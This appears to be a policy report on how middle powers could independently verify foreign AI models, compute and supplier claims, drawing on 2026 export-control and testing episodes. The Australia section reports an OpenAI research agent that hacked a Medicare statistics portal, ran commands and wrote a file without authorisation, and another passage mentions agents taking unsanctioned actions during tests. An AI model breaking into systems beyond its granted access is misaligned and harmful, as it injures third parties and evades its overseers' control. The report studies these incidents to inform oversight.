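# Independent verification of foreign AI by middle powers

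## Middle powers, foreign AI and the meaning of verification

Most governments that use advanced artificial intelligence depend on models that American or Chinese companies trained, running on chips that American companies mostly designed. They know largely what the suppliers choose to tell them about the technology. Independent verification of foreign AI is a proposal for a state to keep the people, equipment, access and legal rights it needs to check for itself claims about somebody else's AI, whether they come from the company that sells a model, the owner of a data centre or another government. It is aimed mainly at middle powers, meaning states with real economic or diplomatic weight that do not host the developers of the most capable models.

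Frontier models are general-purpose AI models (able to do many kinds of task) that are among the most capable available at the time. Developers train these models and customers then run them using compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them.

### Which countries count as middle powers

In the late sixteenth century, the Italian writer Giovanni Botero sorted states into great, middle and small, and described middle states as strong enough to stand without help from others. Modern scholars have never agreed on a test for a "middle power". Some rank states by economic and military strength and take those just below the great powers. Others go by conduct, and look for states that work through international institutions, build coalitions, mediate and specialise in a few issues. Canada, which its prime minister Louis St. Laurent called "a power of the middle rank" after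 the Second World War, fits both descriptions. Britain and France usually rank as great powers by strength, because they have nuclear weapons and permanent seats on the UN Security Council.

"Middle power" has a different meaning in AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that currently hosts no developer of frontier models but still influences how others deploy, buy and regulate them. That influence may come from a large market, rules that neighbours copy, or a seat in negotiations over international norms. Earlier writers on AI had reserved the term for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues widened it, partly because Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in their sample.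 Chatham House, the London policy institute, defines AI middle powers more loosely as countries that cannot compete with the two leaders but still aim to influence how AI develops.

Schwab and colleagues determine which jurisdictions host a frontier developer by using the threshold in a California law, Senate Bill 53, which treats a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. By outside estimates, no company headquartered in any of the twenty jurisdictions had trained a model above that threshold by 30 July 2026.

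France and Canada are closest to the threshold. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models, but their estimated compute is too low to meet it. A single large training run could take either country out of the middle-power category, even though the country would still be just as dependent on American chips.

The sample also includes Britain, though its case is less clear than that suggests. Google DeepMind has its head office in London, but its parent company is American. Schwab and colleagues look at headquarters because they want to know whether a government can regulate at the point where a model acquires its capabilities, and a British law could presumably reach researchers who work in London.

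Sources disagree on whether the European Union, which is not a state but makes law that binds its members, is an AI middle power. *Capability club*, a February 2026 commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, lists it as one, along with Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, a 2026 report by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues from the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, instead ranks it with the United States and China as a broad leader. The report scores countries on every layer of the technology, from minerals and networks to governance, and finds Europe strong in all of them except computing hardware. The disagreement is mostly about what to count. A bloc can be strong in research, networks and rules and still have to rely on a foreign developer's claims about the models its citizens use.

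The United Arab Emirates also passes the test, and it shows how exposed a middle power can be to another government's decisions. Its leading AI firm, G42, entered a partnership with Microsoft in 2024. According to CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a Georgetown University study, the Biden administration supported the deal after expanding its controls on chip exports in 2023. A country in this position is a host state, meaning that it has a foreign-owned or foreign-used data centre on its territory, and it needs another government's permission to equip that data centre with chips.

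### Who holds the chips, data centres, models and services

The AI supply chain starts with chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million "H100-equivalents", a unit that converts each chip into the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed. Nvidia, an American company, accounts for over 60 percent of it, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the Chinese manufacturer Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. American firms design most of the world's AI chips but do not make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip, so the narrowest point in the chain is in Taiwan, one of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied.

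Using customs records and domestic production figures, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, leaving less than a fifth for all other countries. China also trails the United States in the size of single sites. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes Britain, Germany and Japan, once supercomputing powers, as marginal in AI supercomputing.

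Users can reach many of these machines remotely through cloud services, so location only partly determines who can use them. Ownership is as concentrated as location. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. A data centre in a middle power may well belong to one of them.

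China is much closer to the United States in models than in hardware. The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford's index, reports that American companies produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese companies produced 30, double China's total from the year before. By March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percent, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). ECFR counted 13 cutting-edge models from the rest of the world in 2024, against 73 from the United States and China together. The Stanford and ECFR counts seem to use different methods, so they do not show a trend, but in both the United States and China are the leading producers.

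The last link is the service through which most customers use a model, such as a chat application or a paid connection that lets their own software send it requests. Good figures on these services are scarce. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent of the combined AI revenue of two American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. This ratio does not measure shares of the world's use. It leaves out Google and Microsoft, which makes China's position look stronger, and it leaves out people who download a model and pay its maker nothing, which may make that position look weaker.

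### What a customer state can see

How much a government can learn about a foreign model depends heavily on how it gets access to the model. A ministry that subscribes to a service sees the requests its staff send, the answers that come back and whatever documents the supplier publishes. It does not see the model's parameters, the numbers set by training that determine the model's behaviour, or the filters and hidden instructions that the supplier adds around the model. It also cannot easily tell whether the model has changed from one day to the next. The supplier can see the ministry's test questions and can close its account.

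An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. One example is DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that briefly matched the best American one in February 2025. A ministry that downloads such a model can run it on its own machines with no connection to the supplier, repeat a question many times on an unchanged version, alter the model to see what changes, and keep a copy that nobody can withdraw.

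A middle power that has a foreign model's parameters still does not know how the model was made, because the parameters do not come with the training data or a record of how the developer used it. AlgeriaTech, in an account of the Stanford index, reports that developers released 80 of the 95 most notable models of 2025 without their training code, and that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI no longer disclose dataset sizes or training duration for their latest models. Examining the parameters does not fill this gap. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI*, judges that current techniques for understanding a model's inner workings are inadequate for reliably verifying those workings to another party. It adds that many properties of frontier models are hard to verify directly even for the developers.

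Downloading a model therefore lets a middle power confirm which model it has, but leaves much of how the model was made unknown. A subscription doesn't let it confirm which model it is using or how that model was made.

### Evaluation, audit, monitoring and verification

These four words have different meanings, though people often use them interchangeably. One sentence from a supplier, "this model refuses to help with cyberattacks," is enough to show the differences.

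Evaluation means testing a model to learn what it can do and how it behaves. The ministry's testers write several hundred requests for help with cyberattacks, some blunt and some disguised as homework or routine maintenance, send them to the model and count the refusals. This measures how often the model refuses, which would be useful to know even if the supplier had made no claim about it.

Verification means establishing whether a specific claim by another party about its AI system or compute is true. The claim that a model refuses to help with cyberattacks, for example, is too vague to verify. It would need to specify which version of the model it covers, which requests count as help, whether the model refuses always or 99 times in 100, and whether it still refuses when a user rephrases the request fifty times. Governments have mostly not specified such details in their own rules. Schwab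 and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification across sixteen jurisdictions, and the great majority specify a type of test without defining what counts as failing it.

Once the claim is precise, an evaluation can supply evidence for or against it. One useful answer to an attacker disproves "always refuses", but no number of refusals proves it. If testers send 300 requests and the model refuses every one, the upper bound on its failure rate is still about 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. That bound assumes the test requests resemble the ones attackers will send, but attackers choose theirs to get through. Identity matters here too, because a perfect score is worth little if the supplier gave the testers a more cautious version than the one the ministry's staff use every day.

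An audit examines records and procedures. Auditors would ask the supplier for the logs of its own cyberattack tests, check that the tests took place and covered the version on sale, and find out who approved the release. They might never send the model a request. Monitoring is observation that continues after deployment. For example, the ministry tracks the refusal rate each month and notices if it drops after an update. Audits, monitoring and evaluations can all contribute to verification, in which one party tries to find out whether another party's claim is true.

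In practice, only 30 of the 136 provisions allow for an independent third party, while 90 provide for self-assessment. Some provide for both. A country that wants more than the supplier's own report needs independent verification capacity, which is the ability to check a claim without relying on the party that makes it.

### Owning the technology or being able to decide about it

Arguments about dependence on foreign AI usually take place under the heading of "AI sovereignty", and the term covers two different ambitions.

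One is ownership of domestic chips, data centres and models. ECFR leans towards this option because it considers home-grown models more secure than a special relationship with Washington or Beijing, either of which could use the dependence for coercion. It wants middle powers to pool the cost, since none of them can easily afford to catch up alone. The supply chain just described makes ownership difficult. Chatham House concludes that even the United States and China cannot be fully self-sufficient. Tanner and colleagues agree that almost no country could own every layer, and they warn that trying to do so can lead to duplicate or stranded public investment.

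The other ambition is the ability to decide. Tanner and colleagues define AI sovereignty as a spectrum of strategies that increase a country's ability to make independent decisions about critical AI infrastructure, its use and its adoption. A country can move along that spectrum without owning much, by mapping where it depends on others, buying from several suppliers, and insisting on technical standards that let it switch between them. Tanner and colleagues call this "managed interdependence".

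Verification is part of a state's capacity to decide how it uses AI it does not own. The state can choose between suppliers, restrict a model to low-risk work, or refuse to connect it to the power grid. To make these decisions well, it needs alternatives and reliable information about each. Diversification provides the alternatives, but if the information comes only from the sellers, a government with five suppliers has no way to rank their claims.

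Even a government that paid for a national model would have to test it, and unless it also made its own chips, it would have to trust the hardware the model ran on. Ownership does give a government access that nobody abroad can refuse. Verification without ownership lacks that guarantee, and much of the case against it starts from this problem.

### What there is to check

A middle power has three different things to check, and its legal footing changes from one to the next.

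A middle power can check the models it uses in government offices, hospitals, banks and ordinary businesses. The claims to check are what a model can do, what it refuses to do, whether it behaves the same for every customer, and whether the version in service is the one that somebody tested. The government has leverage here because it buys AI and regulates its own market.

A middle power can check the chips and data centres it buys or hosts. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the amount of compute, its location and how it is divided between training and running models among the properties that are verifiable now or in the near future. A host state might want to know whether a foreign tenant that said it would serve local hospitals is instead training a frontier model. The building is under the host state's law, but inspectors cannot tell what the chips are computing by looking at the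 racks.

A middle power can also try to check AI development abroad that could harm it. Such harm can occur before a product is released. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (the British government's tester of advanced models) and two frontier developers each published accounts of AI agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. A country affected by such an incident would have had no contract with the developer and no jurisdiction over the laboratory.

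Outsiders have only a rough knowledge of foreign AI development. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* makes two independent estimates, one by counting chips and the other by working back from the compute China's models would need. Both came to roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but ChinaTalk says it is confident in that figure only to within an order of magnitude. Much of the uncertainty comes from smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, or about a third of the country's total compute.

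## The argument for checking foreign AI, premise by premise

The case for a state to check foreign AI for itself has five premises:

1. The state depends on foreign AI, or foreign AI can harm it.
2. The companies that supply the AI, and the governments those companies answer to, have interests that differ from the state's own.
3. Their assurances can be late, partial or wrong.
4. The state's own check could change what the state does.
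5. The state can afford the check.

Premises 1 to 3 give a government reason to want better information than its suppliers provide. Whether it should pay for that information depends on premises 4 and 5. Events in 2026 produced a good deal of evidence for premises 1 to 3, though some of it supports a remedy other than verification.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released its newest model in two versions. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners to find and fix weaknesses in software. The European Union had negotiated for weeks over access to Mythos, and Anthropic offered access in early June, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

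On 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before transferring Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 or giving any foreign person, including its own employees, access to them anywhere in the world. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies the order as an "Is-Informed Letter". Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it switched off both models for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

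The US government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. At that point Anthropic was still discussing with the government when its foreign Mythos partners could regain access.

The episode supports premise 1, since users in allied countries lost a leading model in an afternoon and their governments could do nothing about it. But the loss was limited, because Fable 5 was three days old and Anthropic's older models kept working. A ministry that went back to the previous model was roughly where it had been the week before. Falling back may become harder. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) predicts that switching will become more expensive as foreign platforms move into factories and infrastructure, because data builds up inside the supplier's systems and staff learn to work with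 one product.

A more serious problem for the argument is that the suspension shows dependence on access, which verification does not fix. Even a government with the best testing laboratory in the world would have lost Fable 5 when everyone else did. Its testers would have lost it too, as Chatham House counts AI safety institutes outside the United States among those that such restrictions shut out. A second supplier or an open-weight model already running on the state's own machines would have helped. An analysis from the University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate access guarantees with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts.

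### Whose interests the supplier serves

The suspension is better evidence for premise 2. Its cause had nothing to do with foreign customers: researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"), and the US government responded with export-control powers it already had. Anton Leicht (2026), who works on AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the effect on allies in *The Moonshot* as "mere collateral damage" of domestic policy. He thinks that the US government did not seriously consider its allies. If he is right, the allied governments that protested were wrong to assume that the decision was about them because it hurt them. Premise 2 requires only that the people making such decisions have other priorities, even if they are not hostile to foreign customers.

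In this case, though, both the supplier and its foreign customers wanted access to continue. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes the grounds for the order and apologises to customers. Companies want to keep earning money abroad. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, notes that Microsoft has even promised Europeans that it would go to court if a government ordered it to cut them off.

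Commercial interest had little effect in June. Anthropic complied the same day, and a lawsuit would have taken far longer than the eighteen days the controls lasted. After the dispute, Anthropic announced that it would give the US government expanded early access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work beside its evaluators, and computing power for its research. The announcement included no comparable promise to any other government. An executive order of 2 June had already set up a voluntary preview, for the US government alone, of models above a classified capability threshold. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at Washington's request, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the case for testing but said he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers."

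Washington may also object to what its partners do together. Brookings discusses a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August, about Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains. In the draft, the department tells governments that signing up is incompatible with membership of "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The immediate target was a new Chinese-led organisation, but the draft does not mention China, and its wording could cover a project among middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent, so the draft is evidence only of what some officials were considering.

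Buying from China does not avoid the problem. Chinese firms must cooperate with their country's security services on demand under the National Intelligence Law.

### Foreign models in military use

The stakes are highest when armed forces depend on the supplier. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) starts with a Ukrainian attack in 2022, when sea drones heading for Russian ships in Crimea lost their connection and washed ashore. Elon Musk, whose company runs the Starlink satellite service, had decided not to activate it there. Ukraine could not have learned what Musk would decide by testing the terminals beforehand.

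Gupta's more distinctive point is that a military buyer inherits the developer's design choices. A foreign product team has selected the training data, set the model's priorities and decided what it should refuse, and the buyer may know little about these choices. She compares this to India's purchase of French Rafale fighters. France withheld the source code for the radar, mission computer and electronic warfare equipment, so India needs French authorisation to make any substantive modification, including adding its own weapons.

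The American military has also had a version of this problem. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to stop it from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI took over within hours. A middle power that disliked a supplier's restrictions could not apply such a label and might have no replacement. It might not even get the same product as the American military, since according to reports that Gupta cites, Anthropic's guidelines for classified American military work will differ from those for its standard models.

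A supplier that runs an AI model on its own servers can change it overnight without telling the customer. Armies have always bought equipment they could not fully inspect, as India did with the Rafale, but it is harder to secretly change a radar bolted into an aircraft. Gupta warns of a "soft kill switch", in which a supplier under pressure from its government slows the service, lets its accuracy slip or substitutes an older version, and can plausibly deny having done so.

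Testing can partly address this. A defence ministry can give the model realistic military requests in peacetime and find out which ones it refuses. It can also send the same set of questions every day and record the answers and response times, which would probably reveal a lasting slowdown or a substituted model. These daily checks would not give advance warning of a slowdown that starts on the day of a battle.

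### What Australia learned, and when

Premise 3 concerns the quality of the information suppliers give, and the clearest case of late information comes from Australia. OpenAI had assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps by itself, and this one lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server.

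This happened on 18 June 2026 in the United States (early on 19 June in Australia). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the rest of the timeline from emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. OpenAI told the Australian government four weeks later, on 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the intrusion, by emailing an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, noticed the email the next day and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's own AI Safety Institute did not hear about the incident until nine days after the email arrived.

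The damage seems to have been small. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the defence minister said the portal held only aggregated figures, and that OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. Australia can partly check OpenAI's claim because it owns the server and any logs the server kept.

The case is mixed evidence for verification. It supports premise 1 and the charge of lateness, because it shows that a model can harm a country that never bought it. But model testing would not have prevented the intrusion, since the agent was not on sale and no Australian tester could have asked for it. OpenAI found the intrusion by searching its own records. The government's systems had missed it, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the investigation would look into why. A legal duty to report such incidents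 within days would have helped more than a testing laboratory, as would better monitoring of the server. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued that governments should first consider enforcing their existing laws against breaking into computers.

Australia caused some of the delay itself by taking nine days to pass the message from a tip-off inbox to the AI Safety Institute. A state that wants to check claims about AI needs somebody who can recognise an important one when it arrives. That part of independent verification capacity is cheap, and it would have helped here.

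The Fable 5 dispute is a more useful example than the Medicare case of assurances that may be wrong. Anthropic maintained that the model's safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any previously deployed model, and said that the US government and the UK AI Security Institute had helped test them before launch. Three days after launch, the US government considered one bypass serious enough to withdraw the model from all foreigners. Anthropic then tested whether other models could reproduce the code demonstration from Amazon's report, and every model it tried could, including its own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also said that by the end of the month, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, had agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong.

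Within three weeks, a foreign ministry had heard that the safeguards were the best ever deployed, then that they were bad enough to justify an emergency order, and then that they had been excellent all along. The order did not give specific details of the concern, even to Anthropic. A ministry with its own test results from before 12 June would have had some basis for deciding whom to believe.

### When a check can change a decision

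Better information is worth paying for only if it could change what the state does. The following example uses invented numbers to make this precise.

A government is deciding whether to deploy a foreign model in its hospitals. Deployment brings a benefit of 10 if the model is sound and a loss of 100 if it has a serious hidden flaw. The chance of such a flaw is 5 percent, and not deploying the model is worth 0. Deploying it unchecked is therefore worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 on average, so a government that has no way to test the model should deploy it.

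Suppose the government can run a test that catches 80 percent of flawed models but wrongly rejects 10 percent of sound ones. The government deploys the model only if it passes.

| Model | Test result | Probability | Outcome | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Pass | 0.855 | Deploy, gain 10 | +8.55 |
| Sound | Fail | 0.095 | Reject | 0 |
| Flawed | Pass | 0.010 | Deploy, lose 100 | −1.00 |
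| Flawed | Fail | 0.040 | Reject | 0 |
| **Total** | | **1.000** | | **+7.55** |

The test raises the expected value from 4.5 to 7.55, so the government should be willing to pay up to 3.05 for it. This holds even though about seven in ten of the models it rejects are sound, because the loss from a flawed model is ten times the gain from a sound one.

The test adds nothing if the government cannot refuse the model, perhaps because the hospitals already run on it, there is no substitute, or a trade agreement depends on the purchase. The model goes into service whatever the result, so the expected value stays at 4.5 and the government loses what it paid for the test.

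The test can also be worthless to a government that is free to refuse, because it can change the decision only when the chance of a flaw, p, is between about 1.2 and 31 percent. Acting on the test avoids 80 × p in losses but gives up 1 × (1 − p) by rejecting sound models, so it is worthwhile only when p is above 1 in 81, or about 1.2 percent. Below that, a failed test is too likely to be a false alarm to justify rejecting the model, given the stakes, and the government should deploy it regardless. If p is above roughly 31 percent, even a pass is not reassuring enough to justify deployment.

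Nobody knows how likely a new frontier model is to have a serious flaw, and it is hard to measure how many flaws a test catches without models whose flaws are already known. But whatever these numbers are, a test is of no use to a government that cannot name a result that would change what it does, except perhaps to help it prepare for the damage.

Refusing a model is also easier with a fallback. If the government has a second, weaker model worth 3 after allowing for its faults, using it in the 13.5 percent of cases where the first model fails raises the total from 7.55 to about 7.96.

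### Access and leverage first

Leicht's view of middle-power strategy poses the most difficulty for verification at premise 4. In an essay on importing AI, Leicht argues that middle powers need the best models but cannot build them, so they should work on securing supply. He wants "compute for access" deals, in which a country offers data-centre capacity to a major developer under a government-backed agreement. The agreement guarantees the government certain capabilities and sets terms for private firms.

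He separates three risks that such deals have to cover. First, an exporter may raise prices or stop supplying the full-strength version, which a country can guard against by being able to change vendors. Second, an exporter may throttle supply because it wants the computing power for its own training runs or for customers at home. A country can limit the effect by buying from providers in several places and building some capacity of its own. Third, an exporter may cut the country off altogether. No importer can fully prevent this, but a country can keep secure facilities for national-security work and a weaker allied model in reserve.

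This argument about priorities applies to verification because a middle power has few specialists and can ask Washington for only so many favours. On Leicht's reasoning, it should presumably use both to get access. The worked example supports him up to a point, because a state needs leverage to refuse a model or demand a better one, and without any it gains nothing from its tests.

Analysts disagree about where the leverage would come from. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), Sam Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues recommend finding positions in the supply chain that the leading countries cannot do without. They consider this valuable in almost every future they examine, and most of all if AI advances quickly and the gap between the best models and cheap alternatives stays wide. A wider gap also means that a state gives up more when it refuses a frontier model that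 has failed its verification test. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, argues that a country can use a chokepoint against the United States only if it can withstand retaliation, including in other areas, which any middle power would find difficult.

Public purchasing may be a safer source of leverage. Brookings puts annual public procurement in the EU at roughly 2 trillion euros, about 13.6 percent of GDP. A buyer that large can attach conditions to its contracts without threatening anyone's chip supply.

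Leicht's deals would themselves need checking. One of the risks he lists is that the customer stops getting the full-powered version, and a customer who has never measured that version will struggle to notice. A contract that promises a level of capability is hard to enforce without a way to measure it. If a middle power can secure access or test models but not both, it should secure access, since it cannot test a model it cannot reach. But a small testing team and a data-centre agreement compete for little except attention, and testing makes the agreement more valuable.

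### Whether British or American testing is enough

Britain and the United States already test frontier models before release, so a third country might reasonably ask what it would gain by testing them again. The worked example makes this objection look strong. If Britain runs the test described above and the model passes, the chance of a flaw drops from 5 percent to just under 1.2 percent. That is slightly below the point at which another test of the same quality stops being useful, so a second government would waste its money by repeating the test, even if its errors were independent of Britain's.

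This holds only if Britain has tested the model, shares what it found and looked for the flaws that matter to the other country, and any of these conditions can fail. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute, though comparable American organisations had access. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* could not verify this independently, and ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relies on the same report, so there is only one source. TNW adds that, if the report is correct, this would be the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch.

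The decision may be a one-off. The British government pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release only a week earlier. But Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expects more like it, and called any British strategy that relies on the testing institute beyond the next two years "unserious". He argues that Washington increasingly regards its lead in AI as a security asset, and may see a British-led network of testers as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

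A country that relies on British testing does not have to take the supplier's word, but it still depends on the supplier's willingness to give Britain access. This is better than relying on the supplier's own claims, because the British institute has reported unflattering findings about the models it tests, and a supplier has less reason to do that.

American testing is more secure, because developers have strong reasons to cooperate with their own government, but it is less suited to foreign needs. RUSI notes that CAISI's mandate has shifted towards national security, and an American security agency has little reason to find out whether a model gives sound medical advice in Korean or misstates Brazilian law. A middle power has most reason to run those tests itself. Flaws involving cyberattacks or biological weapons would be the same everywhere, so for these it makes more sense to use British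 or American results when they exist and keep enough expertise to judge them.

### What the check costs

Testing AI is cheap compared with building it. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than 700 billion dollars on capital investment in 2026, much of it for AI. The EU's current tender for large AI data centres offers up to 10 billion euros of public money. A testing team needs specialists and a modest amount of computing power, and states can share the cost.

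Testers need access as well as money, and access is harder to get. RUSI's own research found that outside evaluators need more of it as models become more sophisticated. The EU has the strongest legal position of any middle power, since Articles 91 and 92 of its AI Act let the Commission's AI Office demand documents and carry out evaluations. But according to RUSI, developers are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September only after months of talks, and by then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1.

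The money for checking foreign AI could instead go to basic security. The University of Surrey analysis recommends that governments keep funding basic security, which still prevents many attacks, and be realistic about how much AI capability a mid-sized country can afford. The Medicare case supports spending on basic security, since the portal had a flaw that any competent attacker might have used. A government that hasn't yet secured its public servers should probably do that before it hires people to test frontier models, though the richer middle powers can do both.

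A check is also more likely to be worth its cost when the state uses the model widely. A test costs about the same whether its result guides one clinic or a national health service, but the possible loss is far larger for the health service. Premise 5 is therefore strongest for models that a government is about to use widely, and weakest for the many small purchases ministries make every month.

### Building a frontier model at home

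Some people argue that testing foreign models is a waste of effort if the suppliers can withdraw or quietly degrade them, and that only a country that builds its own frontier model is sovereign.

Leicht doubts that this can work, but he sets out the best case for it. It assumes that the American government is too volatile for any ally to rely on, and that frontier models give whoever controls them a decisive economic and military advantage. If so, every other country either owns such a model or is at the mercy of those who do, and almost any sacrifice is justified. Leicht accepts the logic but has disputed the assumptions, though he thinks the events of June made both more plausible.

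He then argues that no middle power could pay for the project alone, so it would need a coalition, most likely founded by the EU, Canada and Australia. Governments would have to fund it because private capital markets outside the United States are too shallow. The coalition would have to withstand American pressure over chips, trade and defence, as well as offers to individual members to leave. He suggests that members commit most of the money, talent and infrastructure in advance to make leaving difficult. Even companies with enormous resources have struggled to stay close to the frontier, and one of them, xAI, now rents computing power to Anthropic.

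*Against Comparative Advantage* defends a more modest version. In 1969 the World Bank advised South Korea against making steel, arguing that it had no comparative advantage there. By 1981 the Bank was describing the resulting company, POSCO, as the most efficient steel producer in the world. The essay concludes that countries can create advantages by investing. It proposes a state-backed laboratory that would build a model good enough to use if access to American ones disappeared, without trying to match the American frontier. Having that alternative would also strengthen the country's position in negotiations.

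Both versions address withdrawal, which verification does not, but neither removes the need for verification. The hardware may well stay foreign. Japan's Noetra project, which is building models for robots and industry, plans to run on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, according to Brookings. A country would also keep using foreign models during the years it spent building its own, and probably afterwards for work where its own was weaker. Foreign agents could still break into its servers. The fallback model and the testing team also complement each other, because a fallback makes it easier to reject a foreign model that fails.

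### A coalition to prevent superintelligence

The most radical proposal for middle powers is that they try to stop the race to build superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Middle powers can neither win this race nor order the superpowers to give up. Their default is to ally with one side and hope that it respects their sovereignty after it wins, which the proposal's advocates call the "Vassal's Wager". This bet also requires the winner to keep control of what it has built. The advocates think superintelligence could cause human extinction, and middle powers would have little say over the precautions. For these reasons, the advocates conclude that most middle powers should work together to prevent anyone from developing it.

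The proposed agreement would be binding and could start without the United States or China. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them, following precedents in the treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons. If a country continued towards superintelligence, the penalties would escalate from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and eventually economic isolation. The trade measures are meant to press other countries into joining a separate verification system that would work alongside the agreement.

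Its prospects depend heavily on who joins. A coalition that included Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would control machines and materials that every leading chip needs. But these countries also depend on American protection or trade, and Washington could make separate offers to each of them, as Leicht expects it to do with a coalition that tried to build a frontier model. The objection in *Against Comparative Advantage* is also stronger here, because the coalition would be trying to block what both superpowers regard as a national priority and would have to outlast their retaliation.

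The proposal requires more of verification than any of the others. A ministry that wrongly rejects a sound hospital model loses a useful product, but a coalition that wrongly concludes that a superpower is close to superintelligence could start an embargo against the world's largest economies. If the coalition missed a superpower that really was close, it would have failed at its only purpose. It would have to judge laboratories that had not agreed to inspection, when outside estimates of China's total compute are reliable only to within a factor of ten. Supporters can reply that a small chance of preventing extinction is worth a great deal, and that the superpowers might accept inspection later if the economic pressure worked. But the coalition would still have to make its first accusations without any inspectors in the laboratories.

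## What makes a check independent

Even when someone other than the supplier writes a test report, a government may still be relying on the supplier's word, because the supplier may have chosen the version tested, paid the testers or removed a paragraph before publication. Independence is a matter of degree and depends on six separate conditions: a right of access, choice of what to test, expertise, computing power, funding that the supplier does not control, and freedom to publish the result or act on it.

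Anthropic has a similar but shorter list of conditions for the outside evaluators it admits: expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The list does not mention a right of access, so an evaluator could meet all four conditions and still have to stop work as soon as Anthropic changed its mind.

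### How a finding weakens without each condition

A right of access comes from a law or an enforceable contract. Without that right, a supplier can refuse, delay or shorten a test, and the tests that go ahead may be the ones it expected to pass. Evaluators often lose testing time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with GPT-6 Astra and got four. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

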